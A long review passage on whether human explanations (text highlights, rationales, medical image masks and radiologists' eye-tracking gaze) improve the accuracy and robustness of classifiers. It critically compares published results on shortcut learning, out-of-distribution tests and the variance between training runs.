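Most methods for neural models reward agreement with the highlights, but a model can agree better with the highlights and still classify worse. Zaidan and Eisner saw this in 2008. Their method assumes that annotators tend to highlight the words that matter most, so it looks for classifier weights that predict both the labels and the highlights. But 100 reviews supplied only 100 labels, compared with about 74,000 decisions on whether to highlight a word. In their first experiments, the model predicted the highlights better and the labels noticeably worse. They fixed it by multiplying the highlight term in the training objective by a factor that was typically between 1/300 and 1/50.

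They also had to keep the model from learning separately that people often highlight words such as "great", which would have improved its predictions of the highlights without improving the classifier. So they allowed it to predict a highlight on "great" only by raising the classifier's weight for the word.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied the problem using BERT, a language model from 2018. In MultiRC, one of their datasets, the model reads a short passage and a question and says whether a proposed answer is right. The human rationale is the two to four sentences needed to answer. BERT was right 68.1% of the time when it read the whole passage and about 74% of the time when it read only the human rationale. A model in use can't achieve 74% this way because nobody will mark the passages for it, but the result shows that rationales could help BERT ignore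 distractions.

Researchers usually train one network to pick out the important words and a second to answer from those words alone. Carton and colleagues compared the first network's choices with human rationales, the words people had marked as important. They used F1, a score out of 100 that falls both when the model misses marked words and when it picks unmarked ones. Training the first network on human rationales raised its F1 on MultiRC from 22 to 47, but accuracy stayed at about 67%, a point below ordinary BERT. On e-SNLI, where the model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, F1 rose from 41 to 59 while accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.8%.

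One reason is that the usual explanation loss treats leaving out a needed word and including an irrelevant one as equal mistakes, although the first does much more harm. When Carton and colleagues deleted words at random from the MultiRC rationales, the rationales lost their advantage over the whole passage once about 40% of the words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. In one passage, Susan phones her friends about a birthday party, and the question is how many people she called. A rationale without the word "five" is useless, but an extra sentence about thank-you cards does little damage.

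Another reason is that some rationales don't contain enough information for the model. BERT gave the wrong answer for 26% of the MultiRC rationales when it saw only the rationale, but it got 27% of those right when it saw the whole passage. In FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, one claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human rationale left out the sentence about its real owner, the Wanda Group, which makes the claim harder to reject.

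Carton and colleagues made three changes based on these findings. They penalised missed words more heavily than extra ones, had the model pick whole sentences, and tagged words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones. With all three changes, accuracy on MultiRC rose to 71.2%, 3 points above ordinary BERT. On FEVER, the best combination raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.5%. The best result on e-SNLI was 0.4 points above BERT, but the difference was not significant.

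The MultiRC result is the best of 72 variants, so some of it may be luck. But the three changes do seem to help in general, since each raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points on average across the MultiRC variants. A fourth idea, ignoring the rationales from which BERT couldn't get the right answer, made no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. It may have left too few rationales to learn from.

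### Accuracy on unseen datasets

These gains were all measured on data like the training data, but if the shortcut argument is right, explanations should help most on data from elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues tested this in 2022 with BigBird, a language model from 2020. They trained it on short extracts from film reviews and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and the long film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had used. For sentence pairs, they trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI, a separate dataset for the same task. The table gives accuracy for reviews and, for sentence pairs, F1 averaged over the possible answers. The attribution map is made by multiplying gradients by the input.

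| Test data | Label-only | Squared error | Absolute error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (in-distribution) | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 94.4 |
| Amazon | 90.7 | 90.6 | 92.0 | 89.5 |
| Yelp | 92.1 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 88.0 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 | 90.0 | 95.5 | 84.5 |
| e-SNLI (in-distribution) | 76.2 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| MNLI | 46.2 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 55.3 |

Joshi and colleagues report no significant in-distribution gain on either task. That is clearly right for the film reviews, but on e-SNLI, five of their six criteria raised F1 by nearly 3 points with the gradient map. The runs varied so little that this gain looks like more than chance.

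The out-of-distribution gains are larger, but some are uncertain. On the long film reviews, the three label-only runs had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so at least one must have scored below 86%. The gain with absolute error on these reviews has a standard error of about 4 points, and chance could easily have produced it. The 8-point gain on MNLI with squared error is more reliable, at about 2.7 times its standard error.

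Attention weights gave steadier results than gradients. All six criteria beat the label-only baseline on all three unseen sets of reviews. But these comparisons all use the same three label-only runs, so one bad label-only run would make highlights look better in every comparison. The runs with highlights usually varied much less than the label-only runs, and part of the benefit may be that highlights prevent the occasional bad run.

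A third kind of map, produced by a separate component that learned to score the words, often lowered accuracy. With one criterion, accuracy on the long film reviews fell to 74.7%.

The ranking of the criteria is uncertain too, because Joshi and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout, which may have been the wrong strength for some of them. The sentence-pair baseline also looks weak. BigBird trained only on labels reached an F1 of 76, while ordinary BERT reached 89.7% accuracy on e-SNLI in the experiments by Carton and colleagues. F1 and accuracy aren't the same measure, but the gap suggests that BigBird had more room to improve than a well-trained model would.

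Another test used film reviews that people had rewritten slightly to reverse their meaning. The label-only model classified both the original and the rewritten version correctly 73.9% of the time, and the model trained with absolute error on the gradient map did so 81.5% of the time. On a similar test with sentence pairs, the two models' rates were nearly the same (16.8% and 17.5%).

### Word lists in place of highlights

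Joshi and colleagues also tried marking words automatically, using two published lists of sentiment words, so nobody had to read the training examples. With absolute error and the gradient map, the results were almost the same as with human highlights.

| Test data | Label-only | Human highlights | Word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Yelp | 92.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Long film reviews | 89.8% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
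| Rewritten reviews (pass rate) | 73.9% | 81.5% | 83.5% |

Yessenalina and colleagues found much the same with a far simpler classifier. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the lists contain general knowledge about sentiment, while the highlights are specific to the reviews they came from. The lists did worse on artificial sentences that each tested one skill, such as handling negation or typing errors. Only one of the six combinations of map and criterion tested with word lists had a lower average failure rate than the label-only baseline.

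A list can also contain words the model should ignore. Hate-speech classifiers often treat the mere mention of a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", as a sign of hate. Joshi and colleagues marked such words as unimportant and every other word as important, then measured how much the rate of false alarms differed between posts that mentioned particular groups and posts in general. On posts from the same source as the training data, the ranking criterion cut this measure of bias from 1.11 to 0.56. The other four criteria raised it, to as much as 2.18 with squared error.

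The strict criteria probably failed because, unlike ranking, they also push every unlisted word, even "the", towards the maximum score. Ranking was also the only criterion that significantly raised accuracy on an unseen dataset, from 89.4% to 92.8% on posts from the social network Gab.

### Tests since 2025

BERT and BigBird are old and small by current standards, but newer tests of highlights have mostly used models of about the same size. The broadest of these tests, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), trained four models with 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six datasets. The models were BERT, ModernBERT (a 2024 redesign of BERT), and two that read only from left to right. An explanation loss pushed the attention weights in the last layer towards the human highlights.

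Average performance rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about what chance would give. Only 10 of these gains held up when Kamp and colleagues allowed for the variation between three runs, and five of the 10 were for BERT. The most striking result was in recognising whether a sentence contains an argument, where highlights improved BERT's F1 by 1% on familiar topics and by 14% on new ones. None of the other three models improved on the new topics, although BERT's result fits the idea that explanations help most out of distribution.

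They also looked for a way to predict when highlights would help. Whether a model could classify a text from its highlights alone did not reliably predict the benefit. Carton and colleagues likewise gained nothing by dropping the rationales that BERT couldn't use. The two studies also agree that highlights help less when they leave out relevant words. On a hate-speech dataset where several people had highlighted each post, marking every word that anyone had chosen mostly worked better than marking only those that everyone had chosen.

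In the largest recent test, *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025), Metzner, Gao and colleagues trained models to read pathology reports and name the organ where a cancer began, with 69 possible answers. They had 87,252 labelled reports and 96,679 passages that specialists had highlighted in them. They added each highlighted passage as a short extra training text, because this worked better in preliminary tests than using the highlights as word-by-word labels or to guide the model's attention.

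Highlighted words raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8% with one model and from 90.0% to 90.4% with another. Adding the same number of extra labelled reports raised it more, to 90.3% and 90.8%. The second model also improved on rare cancers, since its F1 averaged over all 69 organs rose from 59.7 to 61.7.

Part of the reason may be that the models hardly needed the highlighted words. When Metzner and colleagues removed those words from the training reports, the first model still reached 88.1% and the second stayed at 90.0%. Pathology reports often mention the organ in several places, and a model trained on so many labelled reports can learn the other clues. The film-review classifier, which lost accuracy without the highlighted phrases, had far fewer training examples.

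Almost no studies have tested human highlights on current large language models. Kamp and colleagues mention two experiments on models such as Mistral-7B, but those put computed attributions into the prompt instead of training on human highlights. Recent work on larger models has used written reasons instead. For example, *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The gains from highlights therefore come from models that had learned much less about language before this training began, so those gains are a poor guide to what highlights would add to a current model.

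## Does marking the relevant region help in medical imaging?

Masks are more likely to help in medicine than highlights are in film reviews. A language model's training text already includes plenty of praise and blame, but labelled medical images are often scarce, and pretraining on everyday photographs teaches a network little about lungs or retinas. Specialists can often point to the disease in an image, and they know many of the shortcuts a network might use instead. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital-specific markers, differences in image resolution, and patient demographics that correlate with disease.

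But specialists' time is expensive, so few images have masks. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* (Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh, 2026) lists four public datasets with outlined lesions for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors recognise by small spots on the retina. The largest has 1,842 images and the smallest 81. By contrast, just two public datasets together supply 15,429 images with a severity grade.

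### Tests on images from the training source

One favourable result comes from quality control of heart scans. A T1 map is an MRI image in which each pixel's value reflects the state of the heart tissue. A program calculates the map from seven images taken during a single breath-hold, so if the patient breathes, the images don't line up and the map is unreliable. In *Deep learning with attention supervision for automated motion artefact detection*, Zhang, Hann and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 2,568 of these maps to judge which of six segments of the heart muscle were spoiled by motion.

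Grad-CAM attribution maps, which show the areas of a network's last convolutional layer that raised a given output, revealed that the label-only network sometimes responded to movement in the stomach or to the wrong segment of the heart. With an added explanation loss that pushed each segment's attribution map towards that segment's outline, AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.897 for single segments and from 0.874 to 0.891 for whole images. On 163 T1 maps that had other faults besides motion, agreement with the human operator rose from 83.2% to 90.6%.

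Across all the T1 maps, agreement rose only from 90.7% to 91.7%. About 90% of the segments had no motion, so a program that labeled every segment "no motion" would have done nearly as well as the label-only network.

Each T1 map had six labels, and these masks, unlike most, showed the network which part of the heart each label referred to. They also took little extra work, because an operator had already outlined the heart muscle to analyse the T1 maps, and outlines drawn by a program worked just as well. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with blanking out the rest of the image. They also did not report how much the results varied between training runs with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the order of the training images.

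Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, did make the comparison with blanking. Their masks came from a segmentation program that takes a text prompt such as "lungs", so people supplied only one instruction per task. Their explanation loss, Locus, applies only when the average attribution outside the mask exceeds the average inside it. They tested it with three networks on six datasets, including skin lesions, chest X-rays, bone tumours and heart MRI.

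Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by 1.1 to 9.6 points and by 4.6 points on average. Blanking out everything outside the mask helped with bone tumours but hurt with skin lesions and tissue samples, so it made almost no difference on average (−0.2 points). An older method tested for comparison, which uses expensive expert-drawn masks and rewards a close match between map and mask, gained 0.9 points on average, much less than the cheap masks with a lenient loss. However, that method was designed for learning from a handful of examples, which may have put it at a disadvantage here.

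The researchers report a single accuracy for each combination and don't show how it varies across seeds, so chance could account for some of the smaller gains. When they varied λ on a set of breast ultrasound images, accuracy was 85.7%, 86.7% or 87.8%, compared with 86.7% for the label-only baseline. Those percentages match 84, 85 and 86 right answers out of 98, so the best settings beat the baseline by one image. They also did not test at another hospital. Locus held up better than the baseline when they blurred the test images and changed their brightness, but a new hospital may differ in other ways.

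Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, provide better evidence on how much results vary. They used breast ultrasound images with outlined lesions and trained each of six networks ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the images for testing. Their explanation loss lowers the average attribution outside the lesion and raises it inside. They also tried a similar approach with regions proposed by CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The table gives test accuracy.

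| Network | Labels only | Regions from CLIP | Lesion masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80.1% | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 71.9% | 76.0% | 83.8% |
| EfficientNet | 83.3% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| ViT | 70.3% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Swin | 85.3% | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| MaxViT | 89.0% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Average | 80.0% | 83.6% | 85.5% |

(The CLIP figures come from a separate set of runs, in which lesion masks averaged 85.4%.)

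The masks added about 12 points to the two weakest networks and 0.6 to the strongest. Choosing a better network therefore helped more than adding masks to a weak one. The label-only ViT's scores had a standard deviation of 10.7 points across the ten runs, so part of the ViT's gain from masks may come from avoiding bad runs.

The CLIP column is harder to explain if masks work by directing the network to the lesion. With CLIP's regions, the attribution maps overlapped the lesions by only 2% to 3%, compared with 34% to 43% with the real masks. Overlap here is the area shared by map and lesion divided by the area that either covers. Yet CLIP's regions produced about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy. Random highlights had a similar effect in the film-review experiments by Yessenalina and colleagues. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of such training is better maps, and that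 the gains in accuracy are more modest and depend on the task.

The retinal study by Alghamdi and colleagues fits that conclusion. Their network gives a separate score and attention map for each of four kinds of lesion. Removing the loss that trained the maps on lesion masks made detection only slightly worse, and using masks for only half of the training images left detection nearly unchanged. The network had trained on 12,703 images with severity grades before it was given any masks, which may be why the masks added little.

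The gains are much larger when labels are very scarce. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes models that sort images into three classes after seeing one, three or five labelled examples of each. On chest X-rays, some models trained with regions marked by experts reached 73% accuracy, while the best model trained without them reached 56%. The credit-assignment argument would lead us to expect this, because five X-rays are consistent with many possible reasons for a label.

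### Colour patches in skin images

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) targeted a particular shortcut. It used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, of which 2,282 were malignant. About half of the benign photographs show a brightly coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer.

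A program found the patches, so nobody had to draw them. It divided each photograph into regions and picked out those whose colour was far from a typical light skin tone. The explanation loss then penalised the patch's contribution to the output. To measure that contribution, the method, called CDEP, splits the result of each layer into a part due to the patch and a part due to everything else. It does this while computing the prediction, so it needs no gradient of a gradient.

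| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Labels only, after removing training images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Each figure is the average of three runs, and the standard deviations were below 0.006, so the gain over the label-only baseline is probably real. But simply discarding every training image with a patch, nearly 10,000 photographs, produced half of the gain on images without patches. Rieger and colleagues did not try painting over the patches, which would have kept those photographs. The poor result for Right for the Right Reasons may be partly due to its memory use, because the researchers had to train it in small batches and couldn't search widely for good settings.

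The shortcut might do the most harm to a patient by leading the network to dismiss a malignant lesion next to a patch as benign. The dataset has no photographs of malignant lesions with patches, so the test could not measure this harm or how much of it the penalty would prevent.

### Two X-ray tasks with a reversed shortcut

Viviano and colleagues built test sets in which the shortcut fails. They also trained every method on data without the shortcut, included plain masking as a control, and averaged each result over ten seeds.

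In one experiment, the task was to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In the 5,542 training films, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 90% of the others came from the NIH. The validation and test films reversed these proportions. Earlier models trained on films from several hospitals had often relied on the patient's shoulder, so the researchers hid the edges of each film with a circular mask that was the same for every patient. Such a mask takes almost no effort to make, and it is closer to a task-wide rule than to a doctor's explanation of each film.

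The other task was to recognise pneumonia, using the boxes that radiologists had drawn for the NIH films. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, which can pass through the chest from front to back or back to front. The two views look different. 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view in the 2,696 training films, and 90% had the other in the validation and test films.

The table gives the AUC on test films. "Reversed" means the shortcut pointed the wrong way in the test films, and "none" means neither the training nor the test films had it. In plain masking, the network trains only on films with the pixels outside the mask shuffled and is tested on whole films.

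| Method | Heart, reversed | Heart, none | Pneumonia, reversed | Pneumonia, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Plain masking | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial variant of ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

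The label-only pneumonia model's AUC of 0.20 was close to the worst possible for a model that uses only the view. In the test films, 10% of the pneumonia cases and 90% of the other films had the view that had signalled pneumonia in training. Given a random pair of one film with pneumonia and one without, a model using only the view would rank them correctly 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and tie them 18% of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.10 when ties count as half. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, which is a very large gain but still short of the 0.76 that ordinary training achieved when the data had no shortcut.

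In the heart task, GradMask added only 0.04 and plain masking only 0.07, each about twice its standard error. Plain masking varied most between seeds, so it isn't clear that it is better than GradMask. Right for the Right Reasons made the model worse. Ordinary training on films without the shortcut scored 0.93, far above any of these methods. The test films were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that balancing the hospitals helps much more than hiding the edges of the film.

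When there was no shortcut, masks brought almost no benefit and sometimes did serious harm. ActDiff fell from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some of the ten runs probably failed to learn the task while others did reasonably well. On the pneumonia task it fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and a few failed runs can't explain that drop because the standard deviation was only 0.02. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons did almost no harm on either task without the shortcut. But neither beat guessing on the pneumonia task when the shortcut was reversed, and the three methods that did beat guessing lost between 0.11 and 0.26 when there was no shortcut.

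The gains on test films with the shortcut reversed are also best cases, because Viviano and colleagues tuned each method on validation films with the same reversal.

### Better overlap did not mean better accuracy

If masks work by making the network rely on the marked region, the models whose attribution maps overlap most with the masks should be the most accurate in the reversed test. Viviano and colleagues found this pattern with their artificial images of crosses, but not with X-rays.

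On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had by far the largest gain in AUC, but the overlap between its maps and the radiologists' boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best overlap, at 0.08, and an AUC of 0.49. These overlap figures use integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the image changes gradually from black to the actual X-ray. ActDiff also had less overlap than the baseline on two other kinds of map. On the heart task, plain masking raised AUC by 0.07, yet its average map showed more reliance on the shoulder than the baseline's.

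They suggest that a network can learn a pattern from inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. A map may then highlight the shoulder even though the network never learned to use the shoulder as a sign of disease. The shortcut in the pneumonia task also has no specific location, because the direction of the beam changes the whole film, including the part inside the box.

They caution that they used small samples and large shifts. But the result undermines the common practice of checking this kind of training by looking at whether the maps have moved to the right place.

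### Why masks can hurt when nothing has changed

Penalizing a model for using the background of an X-ray suppresses real evidence along with any shortcut. As with the two-input model, the penalty helps only if the shortcut fails at test time.

Medical images can contain considerable evidence outside the marked region. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, used a program to outline the lungs in 10,486 NIH X-rays and removed everything else. They trained two networks to recognise five abnormalities, including pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. Tight outlines made detection consistently worse. With a looser outline, which kept the area around the heart and the edges of the lungs, one network did about as well as it did on whole films and was better at recognising films with no abnormality. All the films came from the NIH,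 so any shortcut in the background still worked in the test. The experiment therefore shows that masking can make detection worse, but it could not show a benefit from removing shortcuts.

Films without pneumonia have no box, which creates a further problem that the heart circle avoids. A program can shuffle all of such a film or none of it, but either choice treats it differently from a film with pneumonia. The network may then learn to detect the shuffling instead of the disease. This might be why plain masking scored 0.50, no better than guessing, on the pneumonia task without the shortcut, while the circle lowered the score on the heart task by only 0.03.

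### How would a hospital know which case it is in?

Real changes between hospitals are usually milder than a switch from 90% to 10%, and they vary widely. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained models on X-rays, CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and clinical notes, then tested them on data from elsewhere. AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.68 on average, with drops ranging from 0.02 to 0.37. In the validation study by Chapagai and colleagues, the AUC of one NIH-trained network fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi, probably because the Hanoi labels were more accurate. The starting figures differ because each comparison covers only the diseases labelled at both sites. Avoiding a drop of 0.03 would not justify a mask that hides real evidence.

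The simplest check uses only the training data. A developer can count how often each disease occurs at each hospital, on each scanner and in each view. Such a count would have shown the imbalance between Mount Sinai and the NIH that skewed the predictions of the pneumonia model Zech and colleagues studied. A developer can also test the model on films that break the link between hospital and disease. The heart task had about 550 of these in its training set. Holding some of them back would have shown how the model performs when the shortcut fails, without requiring films from a new hospital.

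Some shortcuts don't appear in any record. Ong Ly and colleagues look for them by shuffling all the pixels in each image and training a new model on the result. Shuffling destroys every shape but keeps the number of bright and dark pixels. If the new model still beats guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, overall brightness must predict the label. They subtract the new model's gain over guessing from the original model's AUC to estimate how well the original would perform elsewhere. On MIMIC-CXR, a large X-ray collection, the original AUC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUC was 0.63, a gain of 0.13 over guessing. The estimate is therefore about 0.72, and the original model's actual AUC at Stanford was 0.73.

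The estimates were too low by 0.04 on average, but some were much further off. For one set of heart traces, the method predicted 0.52 and the real figure was 0.70. Disease can itself change the brightness of an image, so not everything that survives shuffling is a shortcut. The test is also weak evidence of whether masks would help. A mask would not remove a difference in brightness between scanners, because the difference is also present inside the mask. A mask would exclude a small marker in the corner, but the test may miss the marker because shuffling can destroy it.

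Chapagai and colleagues found that looking at attribution maps did not work as a check on a model's answers. For each finding that a model reported, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 would mean no information, and the better of their two networks scored 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. They also combined the maps with the model's confidence, using NIH data to set the weights. With those weights, a map concentrated on the chest counted slightly against an answer. In Hanoi it was a sign that the answer was right, so adding the maps made errors harder to detect there.

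Confidence worked better than map concentration, but not very well. In Hanoi, 57% of the findings this network reported were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered that to 42%, compared with 50% for the half with the most concentrated maps.

They also found a problem that masks aren't designed to fix. At Stanford, the same network caught fewer than 1% of the cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42% at the NIH, yet it still did fairly well at ranking films with the condition above those without it. The cut-off for reporting the disease was wrong for the new hospital. A sample of labelled local films is enough to reset it, and would also show whether the ranking had got worse. But *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a shortcut can work at both the old hospital and the new one, in which case testing at the new hospital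 would miss it.

Hospitals would most like to know whether a model trained with masks does better than a label-only model at a new site when no artificial shortcut is involved. Recent studies have done little to answer this. Hossain and colleagues and Hundal and colleagues tested on held-out images from the datasets they trained on. Alghamdi and colleagues also tested on two outside datasets, with different cameras and patients, and their network detected lesions about as well there as on images from its training sources. Its one very poor result, an AUC of 0.58 for the smallest lesions, was on one of the training sources. Removing the explanation loss made detection only slightly worse, so the masks probably contributed little to the network's performance on the outside datasets.

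## Can clinicians' eye movements replace drawn explanations?

Radiologists already look at each X-ray they read, so an eye tracker could collect a rough mask for every film with almost no extra time, whereas drawing boxes or outlines is a separate task. Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, describe gaze recording as an inexpensive way to find the relevant parts of an image without changing a radiologist's routine.

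The researchers' own dataset shows that eye tracking still takes work. One radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays while an infrared tracker followed his eyes, in 38 sessions over two months, with at most 30 films per session to avoid fatigue. Each session began with a nine-point calibration, which lets the software translate eye positions into screen positions. Even so, when a white dot appeared at random moments, the recorded gaze missed it by an average of 17 pixels horizontally and 54 vertically, on a screen 1,080 pixels high. A team member checked the recordings after each session, and three people corrected the automatic transcripts of his dictation. The researchers aimed for minimal disruption but did not measure how much time the process added.

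The readings were also extra work. Other radiologists had already reported on these X-rays in the clinic, and this radiologist read them again for the dataset, without being told why the patient needed an X-ray. The extra time would be near zero only if hospitals recorded eye movements during the first, clinical reading.

Another public dataset, REFLACX, has 3,032 recordings of five radiologists' gaze as they read 2,616 chest X-rays (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing through experts' eyes*). However, 2,507 of those X-rays have only one reader each. Both datasets use X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,110, so together they cover less than 1% of that collection. A third dataset adds gaze recordings to about 3,000 X-rays labelled for collapsed lung.

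Consent has been simple so far. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) note in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* that an ethics board exempted the REFLACX eye tracking from informed consent. A hospital that recorded its staff every day might find consent harder to get, because the recordings would also show how quickly and carefully each person worked. The main REFLACX files don't identify the radiologist in each recording, which protects the radiologists but prevents anyone from using those files to test a method on a new radiologist's gaze.

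### From gaze points to a training signal

An eye tracker records where the eyes point at least 60 times a second. Software groups these points into fixations, which are pauses at one place, and discards the jumps between them. A typical REFLACX reading has 114 fixations. A program can keep the fixations as a sequence, with a position, start time and duration for each, or merge them into a heatmap.

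Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, use a heatmap to black out the parts of an X-ray that the reader did not look at. Each fixation keeps a circle of the image visible, with a radius in pixels of

r = 50 + (duration in milliseconds × pupil diameter in millimetres) / 10

A 200-millisecond fixation with a 4-millimetre pupil produces a circle with a radius of 130 pixels. Visibility falls steadily from the centre to the edge, so a pixel 65 pixels from the centre keeps about half its brightness. The program adds up the circles, caps the total at full brightness, blurs the result and multiplies the X-ray by it.

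Training can use gaze in several ways, and in each the finished model needs only the image. An explanation loss can push the model's attribution map towards the heatmap. The model can learn to predict the gaze as an auxiliary task alongside the diagnosis. Researchers can also use the heatmap to alter the training images, as in GazeRIB.

Other methods need gaze after training as well as during it, because the model takes it as a second input. A clinician has to read every new film in front of an eye tracker before the model can classify it.

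### Which finding did a glance belong to?

An X-ray may show several abnormalities, but reading it produces one trail of fixations that covers everything the radiologist checked. Lee, Go and colleagues tested ways to match fixations to findings. The REFLACX radiologists had also drawn ellipses around the abnormalities, so the researchers could check whether the highest point of each gaze map fell inside the right ellipse. They did this for 987 findings in 398 patients.

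| How the map was made | Highest point inside the ellipse |
|---|---|
| All gaze from the reading | 40.6% |
| Usual location of the finding, without gaze | 50.4% |
| Gaze from 1.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned the finding until the end of the sentence | 62.1% |
| Gaze combined with timing, usual location and words such as "left" | 78.9% |
| Gaze with weights learned from the ellipses | 82.5% |

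The map in the second row is the same for every patient with that finding, yet it did better than the clinician's gaze recorded over the whole reading of each patient's image. A study that trains on whole-reading heatmaps therefore needs to show that a generic map would not have worked as well.

Gaze contains information about the individual patient. When the researchers replaced each gaze recording with recordings from other patients who had the same finding, described with the same location words, the learned method's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points.

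However, the two best methods still need radiologists to draw ellipses for the training patients, which is the work gaze would replace. Ellipses from a tenth of those patients may be enough, since the method in the fourth row still scored 77.8% with them, although the researchers kept the full set of ellipses for tuning. Both methods also require the time when the radiologist mentioned each finding, so someone has to record and transcribe the dictation. Lee, Go and colleagues did not train an image classifier on their maps, so they did not test whether matching gaze to findings makes a classifier more accurate.

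### Models that need gaze at test time

Karargyris and colleagues tried gaze both as an input and as an auxiliary task. A small network that received the X-ray and a series of gaze heatmaps had an AUC 5% higher than one that received only the X-ray. A larger network that learned to predict both the diagnosis and the heatmap had about the same AUC as a baseline trained only on labels. Only the model that received gaze at test time improved, but the two experiments used different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of how gaze was used.

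One likely reason is that gaze reveals part of the radiologist's judgement. The radiologist made significantly more fixations on films with disease than on normal ones. In *FixationFormer* (Beckmann and Risse, 2026), a model trained on fixations alone chose correctly among three equally common diagnoses 60% of the time. Hase and Bansal's warning about giving a model explanations at test time applies here.

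FixationFormer divides the X-ray into patches and combines each patch with information from the full sequence of fixations. A two-way version also combines each fixation with information from the image. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Model | Karargyris dataset | Collapsed lung | REFLACX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze only | 60.0% | 79.2% | 50.6% |
| Image only | 81.5% | 86.3% | 64.9% |
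| Image and gaze, one-way | 84.1% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Image and gaze, two-way | 82.8% | 86.4% | 68.1% |

The 5-point gain on REFLACX is much larger than the variation between runs. On the Karargyris dataset, the percentages are consistent with a test set of 107 images, so the gain with the one-way model is about three more images classified correctly. Gaze did not help with collapsed lungs, where the gaze-only model predicted the more common label every time.

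Beckmann and Risse did not test the model with shuffled gaze, meaning fixations from a different patient. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra layers that process the gaze. The gaze-only results make it unlikely that the entire gain comes from those layers, at least on the Karargyris dataset and REFLACX.

Pretraining the image network on other MIMIC-CXR films and their written reports improved accuracy more than adding gaze did. When Beckmann and Risse replaced this network with one pretrained on everyday photographs, image-only accuracy on the Karargyris dataset fell from 81.5% to 64.5%, and adding gaze raised it to only 72.9%. The reports already existed, so pretraining on them required no new recordings.

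Beckmann and Risse also re-evaluated GazeGNN, another model that takes gaze as an input. Its published accuracy on the same dataset was 83.2%, but its developers had used the test images to decide which stage of training to report. When Beckmann and Risse used separate validation images for this, GazeGNN's accuracy was 71.0%.

### Models that use gaze only in training

*Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies and found that their tasks, models and tests varied too much to calculate an average effect. The quality of the recordings also varied, because some researchers used laboratory eye trackers and others used glasses or webcams.

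In an early example from 2021, Saab and colleagues trained a network to predict summary statistics of the radiologist's gaze as an auxiliary task. They also recorded the gaze for the collapsed-lung films. In a later comparison by other researchers, their method reached 78.5% accuracy on the Karargyris dataset, 3 points below the image-only network that Beckmann and Risse pretrained on X-rays. Better pretraining can therefore outweigh this use of gaze.

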